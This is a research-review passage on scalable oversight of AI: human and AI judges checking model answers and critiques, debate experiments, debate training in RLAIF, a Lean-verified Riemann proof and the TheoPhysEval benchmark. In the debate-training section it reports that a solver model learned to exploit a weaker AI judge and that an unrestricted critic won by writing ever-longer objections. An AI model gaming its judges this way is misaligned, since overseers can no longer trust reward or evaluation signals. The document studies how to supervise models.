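The same people then judged AI models' work on harder exams, where the models outperformed them. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, wrote the answers and critiques, and a person made only the final judgement.

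| Exam and model | Person alone | AI alone | Person judging AI answers | Person judging AI critiques | Person judging second-level AI critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

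People who read two AI answers did better than either they or the AI did alone, beating the AI by 1.6 to 7.0 points. This fits the idea that checking is easier than solving. But adding more levels of judgement didn't reliably help. In three of the four rows, accuracy dropped at the last step, when people made a third-level judgement, and in the fourth it had already dropped one step earlier. Each drop was only one to three questions, too few to show that the extra level does harm, but the gains were also too small to show that it helps. The experiment also had no comparison with a vote of equal effort.

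Wen, Lou and colleagues needed some variation between answers, so they left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. But the questions it always got wrong are the hardest to supervise, because two answers with the same error give a reader no disagreement to investigate.

In a related test, AI models judged other AI output. When both answers were wrong, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters found the right answer only 1.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma 2 found it 13.6% of the time. When one answer was right, they chose correctly 55.5% and 42.3% of the time. In most settings, the models' critiques didn't improve on their original answers.

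### Debate

Debate gives the critic an opponent. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend different answers and a person decides which is right. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem, because each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Debate might also save time when experts are scarce. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures a debate by the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to reach the right decision, and argues that even complex problems may require very few. That result applies to an idealised judge who always decides correctly from what she reads. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a real judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are beyond her understanding. It adds that most of the encouraging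 experiments hid information from the judge, such as the text under discussion, so the debaters may have helped mainly by quoting from it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that withheld no information from participants. The experiments involved 507 people in total and covered little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the people in each experiment started with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

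In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Random guessing would be right half the time. The debate group started with more mistakes to correct, and with about a hundred people in each experiment, the nine-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

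AI judges, which would be much cheaper than people, did worse. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. When copies of Sonnet 4 with planted beliefs deliberated in groups, those in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view whether or not it was right.

The benefit of a debate may come mostly from the first critique. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of the five model pairs tested, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

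In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solution less often after reading a critique, and summarised the critic's opinion instead. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both problems before relying on a critic, but testing whether the critic beats the judge requires problems with known answers.

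Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model through debate on mathematics problems, with the model playing both solver and critic. The solver's reward was its share of eight votes sampled from a weaker, fixed AI judge, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If six votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

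Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate achieved about 45% of that improvement over training without a critic.

This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. They think that players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, some real flaws take more than 150 words to explain.

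### A proof too long to read, and a physics test with wrong answers

Two results from late 2026 show what is left for people to judge once AI does work that few could check line by line. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line every ten seconds would need more than 20 working years to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after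 several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), along with a later 76,000-line version, which would still take about five working weeks to read at the same pace.

A Lean proof is an ideal case for the verification argument. The checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, so it detects effectively 100% of such errors, and passing the check is strong evidence that a proof has none. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post about similar proofs, lists three problems this check doesn't cover: a proof may assume extra axioms, it may contain shortcuts that skip part of the checking, and the statement it proves may not be the one in its title. Lean can list the axioms, but only a person can judge whether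 the formal statement means what mathematicians meant.

Roughly, the Riemann hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, where ζ is a particular function of complex numbers, then s is either one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, or has a real part of 1/2. Suppose someone wrote a version that covered only values of s with a real part greater than 1. The function is never zero there, so this version would be vacuously true, and the computer would accept a proof of it. But the defect would be in a few lines that experts can read, along with the definitions behind them. Experts had also had time to read a formal version of the hypothesis, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described one for Lean's library more than a year before the proof.

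The physics test had no such checker. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), by Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in theoretical physics and used the experts' own solutions as the answer key. A typical problem would take a leading expert in its specialty about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right with web search.

The model at first seemed to have done worse, because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, however, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in every one of these cases the model's answer matched the corrected solution. Training with the original answer key would have penalized the model for these correct answers.

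The experts could recognise their mistakes once a disagreement showed them where to look, as expected from the verification argument. If the model and the expert had both made the same error, they would not have disagreed, and the error might have gone unnoticed. The problems were also designed to have numerical answers that are easy to compare and hard to guess, and the grading covered only those answers, not the reasoning.

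Chandra and colleagues note that a physicist reaches a calculation like this only late in a project, after building a theory and deciding which questions to ask of it. In their experience, agents asked to propose new problems dwell on details that a person might find uninteresting. A physicist could write in one sentence that the details are uninteresting, but no calculation would show whether she was right.
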